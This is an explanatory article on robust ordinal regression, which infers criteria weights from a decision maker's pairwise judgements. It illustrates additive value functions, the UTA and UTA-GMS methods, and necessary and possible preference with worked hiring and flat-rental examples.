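# Robust ordinal regression: inferring criteria weights from overall judgements

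## Additive value functions, criteria weights and overall judgements

Robust ordinal regression is a family of methods for helping a person rank, or choose among, a limited number of options that differ on several criteria. The person compares a few of the options as wholes, for example by judging one job candidate better than another, and need not explain why. A computer then works out every scoring rule of a given type that agrees with those comparisons, and shows which conclusions about the remaining options hold under all of these rules and which hold under only some. The methods belong to multiple criteria decision analysis, a branch of operational research. They address an old problem in that field, how to find out how much each criterion matters to someone who cannot readily put a number on it.

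The *decision maker* is the person whose preferences the analyst wants to model. The options are *alternatives*, and g_i(a) is the score of alternative a on criterion i. Higher scores are better, so the scale is reversed for a cost. *Ordinal regression revisited* (Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński, 2008), which introduced robust ordinal regression, uses an invented case in which the head of a farm tool company wants to hire an international sales manager. Fifteen candidates have scores between 0 and 100 for sales management experience, international experience and human qualities.

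Before the chief executive has expressed any preference, the scores support only one kind of conclusion. A candidate *dominates* another if he or she scores at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. Fifteen candidates form 105 pairs, and dominance settles 23 of them. Six candidates have nobody who dominates them:

| Candidate | Sales management | International experience | Human qualities |
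|---|---|---|---|
| Bassama | 28 | 18 | 28 |
| Calvet | 26 | 40 | 44 |
| Ferret | 35 | 62 | 25 |
| Frechet | 9 | 62 | 88 |
| Petron | 6 | 15 | 100 |
| Varlot | 62 | 43 | 0 |

So dominance eliminates nine candidates for the job but can't narrow the field further. In *Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding by Constructive Preference Learning*, Słowiński regards dominance as the only objective information in the formulation of such a problem. Ferret and Frechet, for example, tie on international experience, but Ferret is 26 points ahead on sales management and Frechet is 63 points ahead on human qualities. To rank them, one has to know how many points on human qualities make up for one point on sales management, and only the chief executive can provide that information.

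### The additive value function

A common way to bring such preferences in is to give each alternative a single number, built by adding up one contribution per criterion:

U(a) = u₁(g₁(a)) + u₂(g₂(a)) + … + uₙ(gₙ(a))

U is an *additive value function*. Each u_i is a *marginal value function*, which turns the score on one criterion into its part of the total and never falls as the score rises. Alternative a is at least as good as b exactly when U(a) ≥ U(b). The zero and the unit of this scale are arbitrary, so analysts conventionally give the worst score on each criterion a marginal value of 0 and make the marginal values of the best scores add up to 1. Totals then range from 0, for an alternative with the worst score on every criterion, to 1, for one with the best score on every criterion.

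The same function has a second form. Stretch each marginal value function until it runs from 0 to 1, call the result v_i, and put the factor needed to undo the stretching in front:

U(a) = w₁v₁(g₁(a)) + … + wₙvₙ(gₙ(a)), where w_i = u_i(best score on criterion i)

The factors w_i are the *criterion weights*, which are non-negative and sum to 1. Bouyssou, Marchant and colleagues (2015) point out in *Modelling Preferences* that the two forms are equivalent, though the second makes the relative importance of the criteria easier to see. If every v_i is a straight line, U is a *weighted sum*.

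In the hiring case, weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 for the three criteria give weighted sums on the 0–100 scales of 0.374 for Ferret and 0.433 for Frechet, so Frechet is ahead. Weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give 0.394 for Ferret and 0.275 for Frechet, so Ferret is ahead. Neither set of weights looks odd at first sight.

### What a weight measures

A criterion's weight is the value of going from the worst to the best score on that criterion, relative to doing the same on the others. The weight therefore changes when the range of scores changes, even if the decision maker's preferences stay the same.

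In an example from Bouyssou and colleagues, a student is buying a sports car, with prices from €13,000 to €21,000 and acceleration times from 28 to 31 seconds. For a buyer who cares only about these two criteria and always values a one-second reduction in acceleration time at €2,000, the full range of acceleration is worth €6,000 and the full range of price €8,000, so the weight of price is 8/14, or about 0.57. Adding a €25,000 car to the list widens the price range to €12,000 and raises the weight of price to 12/18, or about 0.67, although the buyer would still pay €2,000 for a second.

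The reverse mistake is easier to make and harder to notice. Suppose the buyer had stated the weights 0.57 and 0.43 at the start, and the analyst kept them after the more expensive car was added. The calculation would then treat one second as worth €3,000, a price the buyer never agreed to.

This is why Bouyssou and colleagues call it a critical mistake to assess weights by asking whether one criterion is "more important" than another, a question they say "makes no sense". Whether price is more important than acceleration depends on which difference in price is compared with which difference in acceleration.

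### Independence between criteria

An additive value function requires the criteria to be independent in the decision maker's preferences. If two alternatives have the same score on some criterion, that score must not affect which of the two is better, because it adds the same term to both sides of U(a) ≥ U(b) and the term cancels.

Ferret and Frechet both score 62 for international experience. Under any additive value function, whichever of them ranks higher now would still rank higher if both scored 10 instead. But a chief executive could reasonably prefer Ferret when both score 62 and Frechet when both score 10, because he thinks a manager who has hardly worked abroad has to win over foreign partners by sheer personality. No additive value function can reproduce both preferences, whatever its weights.

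Bouyssou and colleagues give a more formal counterexample from scheduling, where planners often rate a timetable by the constraint it satisfies least well. Suppose two timetables satisfy two constraints to the degrees (0.6, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.7). Their lowest degrees are 0.5 and 0.6, so the second is better. If the shared 0.6 drops to 0.3, the lowest degree of both is 0.3 and they tie. This rule is simple and well motivated, but no additive value function can represent it.

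How much this matters in practice is disputed. According to Bouyssou and colleagues, many decision analysts attribute nearly all such failures to a poor choice of criteria, which would mean that the analyst should revise the criteria and keep the formula. Greco and colleagues concede that the assumption is "rather strong" and justify the additive form by its intuitive meaning and ease of computation. Others have changed the formula to allow for interaction between criteria. Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2025) review several such methods in *Preference Disaggregation Analysis with Criteria Selection in a Regularization Framework*, including one that adds terms for positive and negative interaction to the additive value function.

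In the 1960s Debreu in economics, and Luce and Tukey in psychology, worked out when an additive value function exists. The theory applies to a preference that is complete (it ranks every pair) and transitive, with at least three criteria that make a difference. The scales must be fine enough for a gain on one criterion to offset a loss on another exactly, and no gain can be infinitely large compared with another. Under these conditions, the preference has an additive value function if and only if it is independent. With two criteria, the theorem needs one further condition. The function is unique once the analyst has fixed the zero and the unit.

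That uniqueness depends on a preference over every conceivable combination of scores, though. A decision maker who has compared only three or four candidates has given far less information, so many additive value functions with different weights will generally agree with his comparisons.

### Asking for weights or inferring them

John and Edwards (1978), in *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions*, judged estimating weights to be the most difficult task in applying the additive model. Asking for weights directly and properly requires questions about trade-offs. Bouyssou and colleagues illustrate this with the student and the sports cars. The analyst describes a car that costs €16,500 and has an acceleration time of 29.5 seconds, then asks what time would make a €17,500 car exactly as good, all else being equal. If the answer is 29.2 seconds, the step from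 29.5 to 29.2 has the same value as the €1,000 difference in price. The analyst repeats the question starting from 29.2, gets perhaps 28.9, then 28.7, and continues until the answers cover the scale. Since each step is worth the same €1,000, the answers trace out the marginal value function for acceleration.

In the illustration that function is far from straight. The student values the improvement from 31 to 30 seconds no more than the one from 28.9 to 28.7. The analyst then does the same for every other criterion. The theory behind the procedure is sound, but it takes people a lot of effort, and Bouyssou and colleagues report that practitioners seldom seem to use it. *An Experimental Comparison of Different Approaches to Determining Weights* includes two quicker direct methods, dividing a hundred importance points among the criteria and comparing criteria two at a time. Unless the questions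 mention the ranges, the answers have the defect described above, because nobody can tell which rate of exchange they express.

In indirect elicitation, the decision maker makes *holistic statements*, which are overall judgements such as "Fourny is better than Fleichman", about a few *reference alternatives* that he knows well. The analyst then looks for value functions that reproduce these statements, so the decision maker does not have to state any weights or understand what they are. The reference alternatives may be real or hypothetical, and Słowiński also allows the analyst to take the statements from the person's past decisions.

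The usual argument for inferring weights from overall judgements is that it takes less mental effort. Greco and colleagues made this claim in 2008, and Zhou and colleagues repeated it in 2025. The earlier paper supports it with James March's notion of posterior rationality, that people often discover what they want by interpreting what they have already done. This may describe well how preferences form, but it does not show that whole candidates are easier to compare than single criteria. Someone who compares Ferret with Frechet still has to weigh 26 points on one criterion against 63 on another, even without stating the trade-off. Zhou and colleagues build their method on the premise that people who face many criteria attend to only some of them. If so, an overall judgement may be easy because it leaves some criteria out. Experiments are needed to establish whether overall judgements take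 less effort and whether people make them consistently.

### From one function to all of them

The indirect route uses linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression whose variables must satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. This works because the scores are known and U(a) is linear in the unknown weights, so the judgement "a is better than b" becomes one more linear inequality.

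Srinivasan and Shocker (1973), in *Estimating the Weights for Multiple Attributes in a Composite Criterion*, estimated weights from a single expert's pairwise judgements and extended the procedure to find common weights for several judges. They applied it to build an overall measure of managerial success. Pekelman and Sen (1974), in *Mathematical Programming Models for the Determination of Attribute Weights*, estimated separate weights for each consumer from data on dry cereals and cars. Their model predicted preferences well, especially for the cereals. Interest at this stage was largely in marketing, where firms want to know what buyers would think of a product that does not exist yet.

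Jacquet-Lagreze and Siskos (1982), in *Assessing a set of additive utility functions for multicriteria decision-making*, dropped the requirement that marginal value functions be straight lines. In their method, UTA, the decision maker ranks all the reference alternatives from best to worst. The analyst divides the scale of each criterion into equal pieces and lets the marginal value function have a different slope on each piece. Linear programming then finds the values at the breakpoints that reproduce the ranking with the smallest total error. When that error is zero, many functions usually fit perfectly. Jacquet-Lagreze and Siskos therefore proposed finding functions that make each weight as large or as small as possible and averaging them. The method still produced a single function, and the ranking of all alternatives outside the reference set depended on it.

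A separate line of work in the 1980s started from incomplete knowledge of the weights. Kirkwood and Sarin (1985), in *Ranking with Partial Information*, derived conditions under which partial information about the weights is enough to rank a given pair of alternatives, and combined the pairwise results into a partial ranking. They applied the method to choosing materials for containing nuclear waste. Hazen (1986), in *Partial Information, Dominance, and Potential Optimality in Multiattribute Utility Theory*, studied cases where a decision maker's statements only partly determine the function. He asked whether the statements are consistent with one another, whether they imply that one alternative is better than another, and whether a given alternative could still be the best.

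Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński combined the two lines of research in 2008. Their method, UTA-GMS, keeps every additive value function that reproduces the holistic statements, calls these functions *compatible*, and draws conclusions from the whole set. They criticised earlier methods on four grounds. First, choosing one function from the many that fit is either arbitrary or left to the decision maker, who must then interpret the shapes of marginal value functions, which most people find hard. Second, UTA divides each scale into an arbitrary number of pieces, so UTA-GMS instead admits any marginal value function that never decreases. Third, most methods required the decision maker to set limits on the weights or the marginal value functions, although people may find it hard to see how a given function leads to a given ranking. Fourth, methods that infer a function from holistic statements usually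 processed all the statements at once, which made it hard to trace a result back to any one of them. UTA-GMS asks only for pairwise comparisons of reference alternatives, which need not form a complete ranking, and the decision maker can supply them a few at a time.

In the hiring case, the chief executive has sat in on four interviews. He considers Ferret and Frechet equally good, Fourny less good than either, and Fleichman less good than Fourny. Dominance had already settled three of the six pairwise comparisons in this ranking, because Ferret dominates both Fourny and Fleichman, and Frechet dominates Fleichman. The tie between Ferret and Frechet then implies that Frechet is at least as good as Fourny, though not necessarily better. Almost all the new information therefore comes from two judgements, that Ferret and Frechet are equally good and that Fourny is better than Fleichman.

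## How a few pairwise judgements define a set of weights

Suppose someone is looking for a flat to rent and cares about price, commute and space. An analyst has scored four flats from 0 to 100 on each criterion. Low rents get high scores for price, and short journeys get high scores for commute.

| Flat | Price | Commute | Space |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| B | 40 | 70 | 50 |
| C | 50 | 60 | 30 |
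| D | 60 | 20 | 60 |

No flat dominates another, so the scores alone don't determine a ranking. The analyst assumes that a weighted sum can describe the tenant's preferences. The sum has three unknown weights, w₁ for price, w₂ for commute and w₃ for space, which are non-negative and add up to 1. The tenant says only that A is better than B and that C is better than D.

### Two judgements leave a triangle

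If A is better than B, A must have the larger weighted sum:

80w₁ + 20w₂ + 50w₃ > 40w₁ + 70w₂ + 50w₃

Both flats score 50 for space, so the space terms cancel, leaving 40w₁ > 50w₂, or 4w₁ > 5w₂. Flat A is 40 points ahead on price and 50 behind on commute, so the tenant's preference makes sense only if the price weight is more than 1.25 times the commute weight. This judgement gives no information about the weight of space.

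The second judgement works the same way:

50w₁ + 60w₂ + 30w₃ > 60w₁ + 20w₂ + 60w₃

This simplifies to 40w₂ > 10w₁ + 30w₃, or 4w₂ > w₁ + 3w₃. Flat C has a much better commute than D but is slightly worse on price and a good deal worse on space, so the commute weight has to be large enough to make up for both.

Because the weights add up to 1, any two of them determine the third, so the possible weight vectors form a triangle. Each corner gives all the weight to one criterion. Each judgement cuts the triangle along a straight line and keeps one side. The first judgement alone keeps 44% of the area and the second alone keeps 46%. Together they keep 7.1%, much less than the 20% one gets by multiplying the two shares, because the first limits the commute weight relative to the price weight, while the second requires a substantial commute weight.

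What remains is a smaller triangle. Its sides lie on the lines 4w₁ = 5w₂, 4w₂ = w₁ + 3w₃ and w₃ = 0, and its corners are the points where two of these lines meet:

- With w₃ = 0 and 4w₁ = 5w₂, the weights are (5/9, 4/9, 0).
- With w₃ = 0 and 4w₂ = w₁, they are (4/5, 1/5, 0).
- With 4w₁ = 5w₂ and 4w₂ = w₁ + 3w₃, the first equation gives w₁ = (5/4)w₂ and the second then gives w₃ = (11/12)w₂. Since the three add up to 1, the weights are (15/38, 12/38, 11/38).

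The triangle's share of the whole is 121/1710, or 7.1%, which is the absolute value of the determinant of the 3 × 3 matrix whose rows are the three corners. The corners bound the compatible set but don't belong to it, because at each corner at least one of the two judgements holds only as a tie.

The two judgements have ruled out 93% of all weight vectors, but the price weight can still be anything between 0.39 and 0.80, the commute weight between 0.20 and 0.44, and the space weight between 0 and 0.29. These ranges are still wide because a region's area shrinks much faster than its widths. They also make the set look larger than it is. For example, the weights (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) fall within all three ranges but are not in the set, because they give D 50 points and C only 47.5.

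One can also find the limits on the price weight without a drawing. *Using a Segmenting Description approach in Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding* (Kadziński, Badura and Figueira, 2019) applies a method that Bernard Roy proposed in the 1960s, which eliminates the unknowns one after another. Replacing w₃ by 1 − w₁ − w₂ turns the second judgement into a lower limit on the commute weight, w₂ > (3 − 2w₁)/7. The first judgement gives an upper limit, w₂ < 4w₁/5, and the rule that w₃ cannot be negative gives another, w₂ ≤ 1 − w₁. A suitable w₂ exists only if the lower limit is below both upper limits. It is below 4w₁/5 when w₁ > 15/38, and below 1 − w₁ when w₁ < 4/5.

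This method is attractive because it records where each limit comes from. Here the lower limit on the price weight depends on both judgements. The upper limit depends only on the preference for C over D and on space not having a negative weight, so it would still hold if the tenant withdrew the preference for A over B.

### Why finitely many judgements leave a set

The flat example is typical. Any weights inside the triangle can change slightly while both leads stay positive. For instance, the weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) put A 9 points ahead of B and C 3 points ahead of D. If each weight changes by at most δ, the first lead changes by at most 90δ and the second by at most 80δ, because the absolute score differences sum to 90 and 80. So both leads stay positive if each weight moves by at most 0.037 in either direction and the total stays at 1.

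The same reasoning works for any finite list of strict preferences. If a weight vector satisfies them all, the preferred flat in each pair scores strictly higher, so the weights can change by some amount before that preference fails. Because the list is finite, the smallest of these amounts is also greater than zero, so every compatible vector has other compatible vectors around it. The tenant could compare a hundred more pairs of flats and make the set very small, but strict preferences would never reduce it to one point.

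The classical uniqueness theorem assumes an infinite list, which need not have a smallest positive tolerance. In *Minimal Conditions for Additive Conjoint Measurement and Qualitative Probability*, Narens (1974) describes two separate sets of proof techniques in measurement theory. The techniques for infinite structures construct the scale, while those for finite structures basically consist of solving finite sets of inequalities, as the analyst does with the flats.

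Even a long list of comparisons can leave a wide range of possible weights. Beuthe and Scannella (1996), in *Applications comparées des méthodes d'analyse multicritère UTA*, started from a formula for rating Belgian road projects, a weighted sum of six criteria. They used the formula in place of a decision maker to rank 25 projects, or 300 pairs, and designed the projects to make the comparisons as informative as possible. The socio-economic criterion has a weight of 0.20 in the formula, but its weight ranged from 0.086 to 0.280 among the functions that reproduced the ranking. The range is wide partly because Beuthe and Scannella did not require the marginal value functions to be straight lines. When they added comparisons of how strong successive preferences in the ranking were, the range narrowed to 0.150 to 0.237.

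A statement of indifference gives an equation instead of an inequality. If the tenant had called A and B equally good, the weights would have to satisfy 4w₁ = 5w₂. Only the points on a line would remain, so the set would lose a dimension. If the tenant had also called C and D equally good, only the point where the two lines cross would remain, and the weights would be exactly (15/38, 12/38, 11/38).

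In general, if n weights add up to 1, only n − 1 of them are free, so n − 1 independent indifference statements determine them all. Statements are independent if none of their equations follows from the others. If A and B are already tied, a tie between two flats with scores (70, 10, 80) and (30, 60, 80) adds nothing, because the score differences are the same and again give 4w₁ = 5w₂. Roberts, in *Uniqueness in Finite Measurement*, surveys several kinds of measurement on finite sets, including additive value functions, and treats uniqueness in each as a question about finite systems of linear equations.

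In the hiring case, the chief executive makes one statement of each kind. Under a weighted sum, the tie between Ferret and Frechet gives 26w₁ = 63w₃, where w₁ is the weight of sales management and w₃ that of human qualities. This reduces the triangle of possible weights to a line. The preference for Fourny over Fleichman gives 18w₁ > 25w₂, which shortens the line to a segment where w₁ is between 0.47 and 0.71. Together, the two statements fix the ratio of w₁ to w₃ and leave w₂ between 0 and 0.34.

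An analyst who wants a unique answer can ask for ties, as in the trade-off questions about sports cars. Auriau, Belahcène and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information*, use the example of an electric car that costs €30,000 and has a range of 200 km. The analyst asks two people at what price a car with a range of 400 km would be just as good. They answer €34,000 and €43,000, but the analyst doesn't know who gave which answer. Auriau and colleagues prove that a finite number of such questions is still enough to recover both people's value functions exactly. They assume that each marginal value function consists of straight pieces, that the analyst knows where the pieces join, and that all answers are correct.

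The last assumption is hard to satisfy with real people. Someone who answers €34,000 has probably rounded, but an equation treats the figure as exact. The chief executive may have called Ferret and Frechet equally good because he couldn't choose between them, not because 26 points on one criterion are worth exactly 63 on the other. A strict preference is a weaker claim than an equality, so it narrows the weights less but is less likely to exclude the right ones.

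### The general constraint system

The method UTA extends the same idea to marginal value functions that are not straight lines. Let criterion i have a scale from α_i, the worst score, to β_i, the best. The analyst divides the scale into γ_i equal pieces, which gives the breakpoints

x_i^j = α_i + j(β_i − α_i)/γ_i, for j = 0, 1, …, γ_i

The unknowns are the marginal values at these points. Between two neighbouring breakpoints the function is a straight line, so for a score g between x_i^j and x_i^(j+1)

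u_i(g) = u_i(x_i^j) + [(g − x_i^j)/(x_i^(j+1) − x_i^j)] × [u_i(x_i^(j+1)) − u_i(x_i^j)]

The fraction in the first bracket is a known number, so the marginal value of every alternative is a linear expression in the unknowns. A compatible value function then has to satisfy the following constraints:

- Normalisation: u_i(α_i) = 0 for every criterion, and u₁(β₁) + … + uₙ(βₙ) = 1.
- Monotonicity: u_i(x_i^(j+1)) ≥ u_i(x_i^j), so that a better score never lowers the value.
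- Strict preference: U(a) > U(b) whenever the decision maker judges a better than b.
- Indifference: U(a) = U(b) whenever the decision maker judges them equally good.

If every scale has just one piece, the weights u_i(β_i) are the only unknowns, and the system becomes the one solved above for the flats.

With two pieces per criterion, the breakpoints in the flat example are 0, 50 and 100. Let p_i be the value gained between 0 and 50 on criterion i, and q_i the value gained between 50 and 100. Flat A's price score of 80 is worth p₁ + 0.6q₁, since 80 lies six tenths of the way from 50 to 100, while B's score of 40 is worth 0.8p₁. Working out the other scores in the same way turns the preference for A over B into

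0.2p₁ + 0.6q₁ > 0.6p₂ + 0.4q₂

If each function is a straight line, p_i and q_i both equal half the weight, and the inequality reduces to 4w₁ > 5w₂ as before.

The six gains are non-negative and add up to 1, as the weights did. A function made of straight pieces is therefore a weighted sum with more weights, and the argument about finite lists of preferences applies unchanged. *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026) still describes value functions by these gains. The extra flexibility adds unknowns, so fixing the function in the flat example would now take five independent indifference statements instead of two. The road study had six criteria with four pieces each, which gave 24 gains, 23 of them free.

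In UTA-GMS, Greco and colleagues instead place the breakpoints at the scores of the reference alternatives. For price in the flat example, the breakpoints are 40, 50, 60 and 80, plus the two ends of the scale. They require only that the marginal values never fall from one breakpoint to the next, because the comparisons don't depend on what the function does in between. To compare a new flat with the others, the analyst adds its scores as breakpoints. The problem still has finitely many unknowns and only linear constraints.

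The system can also include other kinds of statement. In *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco (2023) let the decision maker say that they prefer a to b at least as strongly as they prefer c to d. This adds the linear inequality U(a) − U(b) ≥ U(c) − U(d).

Because every constraint is linear, the compatible set is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two compatible value functions is also compatible. Every price weight between 0.39 and 0.80 therefore occurs somewhere in the tenant's triangle, and two linear programs, one minimising w₁ and the other maximising it, are enough to find these limits.

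### The margin ε and the test for an empty set

Linear programming can handle "at least" conditions but not "more than" conditions. If w₁ < 0.8, for example, w₁ has no largest value, since it can always get a little closer to 0.8. Analysts therefore replace U(a) > U(b) with U(a) ≥ U(b) + ε, where ε is a small positive number.

In UTA the analyst fixes ε in advance. To allow for rankings that no function can reproduce, the program also gives each reference alternative error terms. Jacquet-Lagreze and Siskos originally used one per alternative. In Siskos (2018), *UTA Methods & Applications*, the improved version from 1985 has two, σ⁺ and σ⁻, so that the program can correct a value upwards or downwards. In the notation of Greco and colleagues, the linear program is:

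- Minimise F, the sum of σ⁺(a) + σ⁻(a) over all reference alternatives.
- For every pair in which a ranks directly above b, require U(a) + σ⁺(a) − σ⁻(a) ≥ U(b) + σ⁺(b) − σ⁻(b) + ε.
- For every tie, require the two corrected values to be equal.
- Keep the normalisation and monotonicity constraints, and let no error be negative.

If the minimum of F is zero, at least one value function reproduces the whole ranking. If the minimum is greater than zero, no function of the chosen type reproduces the ranking with the chosen margin, and the analyst has to find out why.

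Even a small ε can greatly narrow the set of compatible weights. If total value runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, A must score at least 0.05 more than B, and C at least 0.05 more than D. The price weight then lies between 0.55 and 0.70 instead of between 0.39 and 0.80, and the compatible set shrinks from 7.1% of all weight vectors to 0.9%. This extra precision comes entirely from the analyst's choice of ε, since the tenant has supplied no new information. Siskos uses 0.05 in the worked example in his slides. With ε at 0.08, no weights would satisfy both of the tenant's judgements about the flats, so the judgements would appear contradictory even though they are consistent.

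Beuthe and Scannella point out that the margin can affect the solution and advise starting with a low value. In their own study, they also required each marginal value function to rise by at least 0.01 on each of its four pieces, which guarantees every criterion a weight of at least 0.04. For two of the six criteria, the lowest compatible weight was exactly 0.04, so that lower limit reflects the requirement and not the ranking of the 25 projects.

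A second approach avoids choosing a margin by making ε an unknown. The program drops the error terms and maximises ε, subject to U(a) ≥ U(b) + ε for every strict preference and to all the other constraints. As Arcidiacono and colleagues explain, a compatible function exists if the maximum is greater than zero. None exists if the maximum is zero or negative, or if the program has no solution. If the maximum is exactly zero, the constraints can be met only by treating at least one strict preference as a tie.

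For the flats, A's lead over B is 0.4w₁ − 0.5w₂, and C's lead over D is 0.4w₂ − 0.1w₁ − 0.3w₃. The smaller of the two leads is largest at the weights (9/14, 5/14, 0), where both are 0.079. Since this maximum is positive, some weighted sum agrees with both judgements.

The solution deserves some suspicion because it gives space no weight, although the tenant never said that space doesn't matter. *PREF-XAI* (Greco, Karolczak and colleagues, 2026) uses the same program to infer how much weight a person gives to different features of an explanation, and describes its solution as lying deep inside the compatible set. In the flat example, the solution lies on the edge of that set. Maximising ε keeps the solution away from ties between the compared flats, but not from a weight of zero. This is harmless when the analyst only needs to know whether the set is empty, but it would matter if the analyst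 presented (9/14, 5/14, 0) to the tenant as the tenant's own weights.

### Why a single solution is arbitrary

Every compatible function reduces the total error in UTA to zero, so the linear program gives no reason to choose one over another. The function the software returns depends on details of the algorithm, such as where it starts.

The choice can decide how the flats rank. These are the weighted sums at two corners of the tenant's triangle:

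| Flat | Weights (5/9, 4/9, 0) | Weights (4/5, 1/5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 53.3 | 68.0 |
| B | 53.3 | 46.0 |
| C | 54.4 | 52.0 |
| D | 42.2 | 52.0 |

The tenant has never compared B with D. B is 11 points ahead at the first corner, and D is 6 points ahead at the second. The top flat also changes, from C, which leads narrowly, to A. Each corner has a tie between two flats that the tenant did compare, but moving slightly into the triangle breaks the tie without changing the other results. At (0.56, 0.44, 0), A beats B and C beats D, as the tenant said, and B is still well ahead of D. At (0.79, 0.21, 0), both judgements also hold, but D is ahead of B.

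So an analyst who reported only the first solution would tell the tenant that B is better than D, and one who reported only the second would say the opposite, even though both sets of weights are consistent with everything the tenant said.

Siskos works through a larger case, in which a commuter ranks five ways of getting to work: a suburban train first, two metro routes tied for second, then a bus and finally a taxi. The criteria are price, journey time and comfort. Three functions that reproduce this ranking perfectly, each chosen to maximise one of the weights, give price a weight of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.53. Even the complete ranking therefore doesn't determine whether price matters a great deal to the commuter or hardly at all. The solution Siskos obtains before this check gives price a weight of 0.50 and comfort 0.40. Someone who saw only that solution could easily conclude that comfort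 is important to the commuter, although one of the three functions gives it no weight.

Beuthe and Scannella note that all error-free solutions agree on the order of the alternatives the decision maker has already ranked. The solutions can disagree about the remaining alternatives, which are the ones the decision maker wants help with. The analyst can ask for more judgements, which Beuthe and Scannella consider perfectly legitimate but potentially laborious. Analysts have also devised rules for picking a central or otherwise representative function, but any such rule favours one part of the compatible set, a preference the decision maker never expressed.

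## Conclusions that hold for all or for some compatible functions

An analyst who does not want to favour one part of the compatible set can check each conclusion against the whole of it. Suppose four more flats come onto the market, and the tenant has not yet compared any of them with anything:

| Flat | Price | Commute | Space |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 70 | 40 | 20 |
| F | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| G | 60 | 50 | 30 |
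| H | 40 | 40 | 50 |

Greco and colleagues call one alternative *necessarily preferred* to another if it is at least as good under every compatible value function, and *possibly preferred* if this holds for at least one. Both definitions allow ties. They require that a compatible function exist, because any claim is true of every member of an empty set.

### Testing a pair of flats

G does not dominate H, because H has 20 more points for space. G's lead in the weighted sum is 20w₁ + 10w₂ − 20w₃, and H can come out ahead only if some weights in the tenant's triangle make this negative. A linear expression reaches its smallest and largest values over a triangle at the corners, so it is enough to calculate the lead at those three points. The table also gives E's lead over F, which is 30w₁ − 10w₂ − 40w₃.

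| Corner | G's lead over H | E's lead over F |
|---|---|---|
| (5/9, 4/9, 0) | 15.6 | 12.2 |
| (4/5, 1/5, 0) | 18.0 | 22.0 |
| (15/38, 12/38, 11/38) | 5.3 | −2.9 |

G scores at least 5.3 points more than H throughout the triangle, so it is necessarily preferred to H. The tenant has said nothing about either flat, but anyone who uses a weighted sum and prefers A to B and C to D must rank G above H. E scores higher than F at two corners of the triangle, but F scores slightly higher at and near the third, so each is possibly preferred to the other.

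The analyst can explain the first result to the tenant without mentioning corners. G's lead over H equals one third of A's lead over B, plus two thirds of C's lead over D, plus 13.3w₁. The tenant's judgements make the first two terms positive, and the third can't be negative. The duality theorem of linear programming implies that every necessary preference has an argument of this kind.

With more criteria, the compatible set soon has too many corners to list. Greco and colleagues therefore solve two linear programs for a pair a and b:

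- d(a, b) is the minimum of U(a) − U(b) over the compatible set. Alternative a is necessarily preferred to b exactly when d(a, b) ≥ 0.
- D(a, b) is the maximum of U(a) − U(b) over the same set. Alternative a is possibly preferred to b exactly when D(a, b) ≥ 0.

The largest lead of a over b is the smallest lead of b over a with the sign reversed, so D(a, b) = −d(b, a). One minimisation for each ordered pair therefore gives both relations, so eight flats need 56 small programs. *Best-Worst Disaggregation* (Brunelli, Liang and Rezaei, 2024) uses the maximum instead. The decision maker states how many times better the best reference alternative is than each of the others, and how many times better each is than the worst. The paper's definition of necessary preference is stricter because it excludes ties: b is necessarily preferred to a only if D(a, b) is below zero.

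### Ties at the edge of the set

A and B tie at two corners of the triangle, so a program that included those corners would classify B as possibly as good as A, although the tenant has said that A is better. Greco and colleagues exclude the corners with a small fixed margin ε, as in UTA.

Such a margin can create necessary preferences that the judgements do not support. Setting ε to 0.05 excludes the weights that favour F. E then scores at least 9 points more than F on the 0–100 scale under all the remaining weights, and the analyst would report a necessary preference that depends entirely on ε. In this example, any margin above about 0.012 creates this preference.

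*Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) instead makes ε an unknown, as in the test for an empty set. To check whether E is necessarily preferred to F, the program adds U(F) ≥ U(E) + ε to the constraints for the tenant's two judgements and maximises ε. The preference for E is necessary if ε cannot be positive. Here the maximum is 0.0086, at weights of about (0.42, 0.32, 0.26). These weights rank F above E, so the preference for E is not necessary.

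### Properties of the two relations

Necessary preference is reflexive, since U(a) = U(a) under any function. It is also transitive, because if U(a) ≥ U(b) and U(b) ≥ U(c) under every compatible function, then U(a) ≥ U(c) under every compatible function. The tenant's judgements make G necessarily preferred to C, and C to D, so it follows without further calculation that G is necessarily preferred to D. The relation is usually incomplete, because some pairs, such as E and F, have no necessary preference in either direction. The result is a partial ranking, which software can draw as a diagram of arrows.

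Possible preference is complete, because it requires only one compatible function, and any such function puts a at least level with b or b at least level with a. But it need not be transitive, because a may be possibly preferred to b under one function and b to c under another. Near the corner (15/38, 12/38, 11/38), B is ahead of C by about 5 points. Near (5/9, 4/9, 0), C is ahead of A by about 1 point. So B is possibly preferred to C, and C to A, yet no compatible weights put B at least level with A. Greco and colleagues call the relation a "possible ranking", which is slightly misleading because it may not order the alternatives.

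If no compatible function makes a at least as good as b, and none makes b at least as good as c, then all of them put c ahead of b and b ahead of a, so none makes a at least as good as c. Corrente, Greco and Słowiński (2012), in *Robust Ordinal Regression in case of Imprecise Evaluations*, point out that if a is necessarily preferred to b and b is possibly preferred to c, then a is possibly preferred to c. This holds because some compatible function puts b at least level with c, and that same function must put a at least level with b.

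For any two alternatives a and b, a is necessarily preferred to b or b is possibly preferred to a, because either a is at least as good as b under every compatible function or some compatible function ranks b strictly higher. Both preferences can hold at once if a and b tie under some compatible function.

These proofs require only a collection of complete rankings, one for each compatible function, and don't use the fact that U is a sum. Giarlotta and Greco (2013), in *Necessary and possible preference structures*, build a general theory from this starting point. Economists usually model a preference as a complete and transitive relation. Actual preferences often fail one of these conditions, and the common remedy is to drop the one that fails. Giarlotta and Greco keep both conditions but divide them between two relations.

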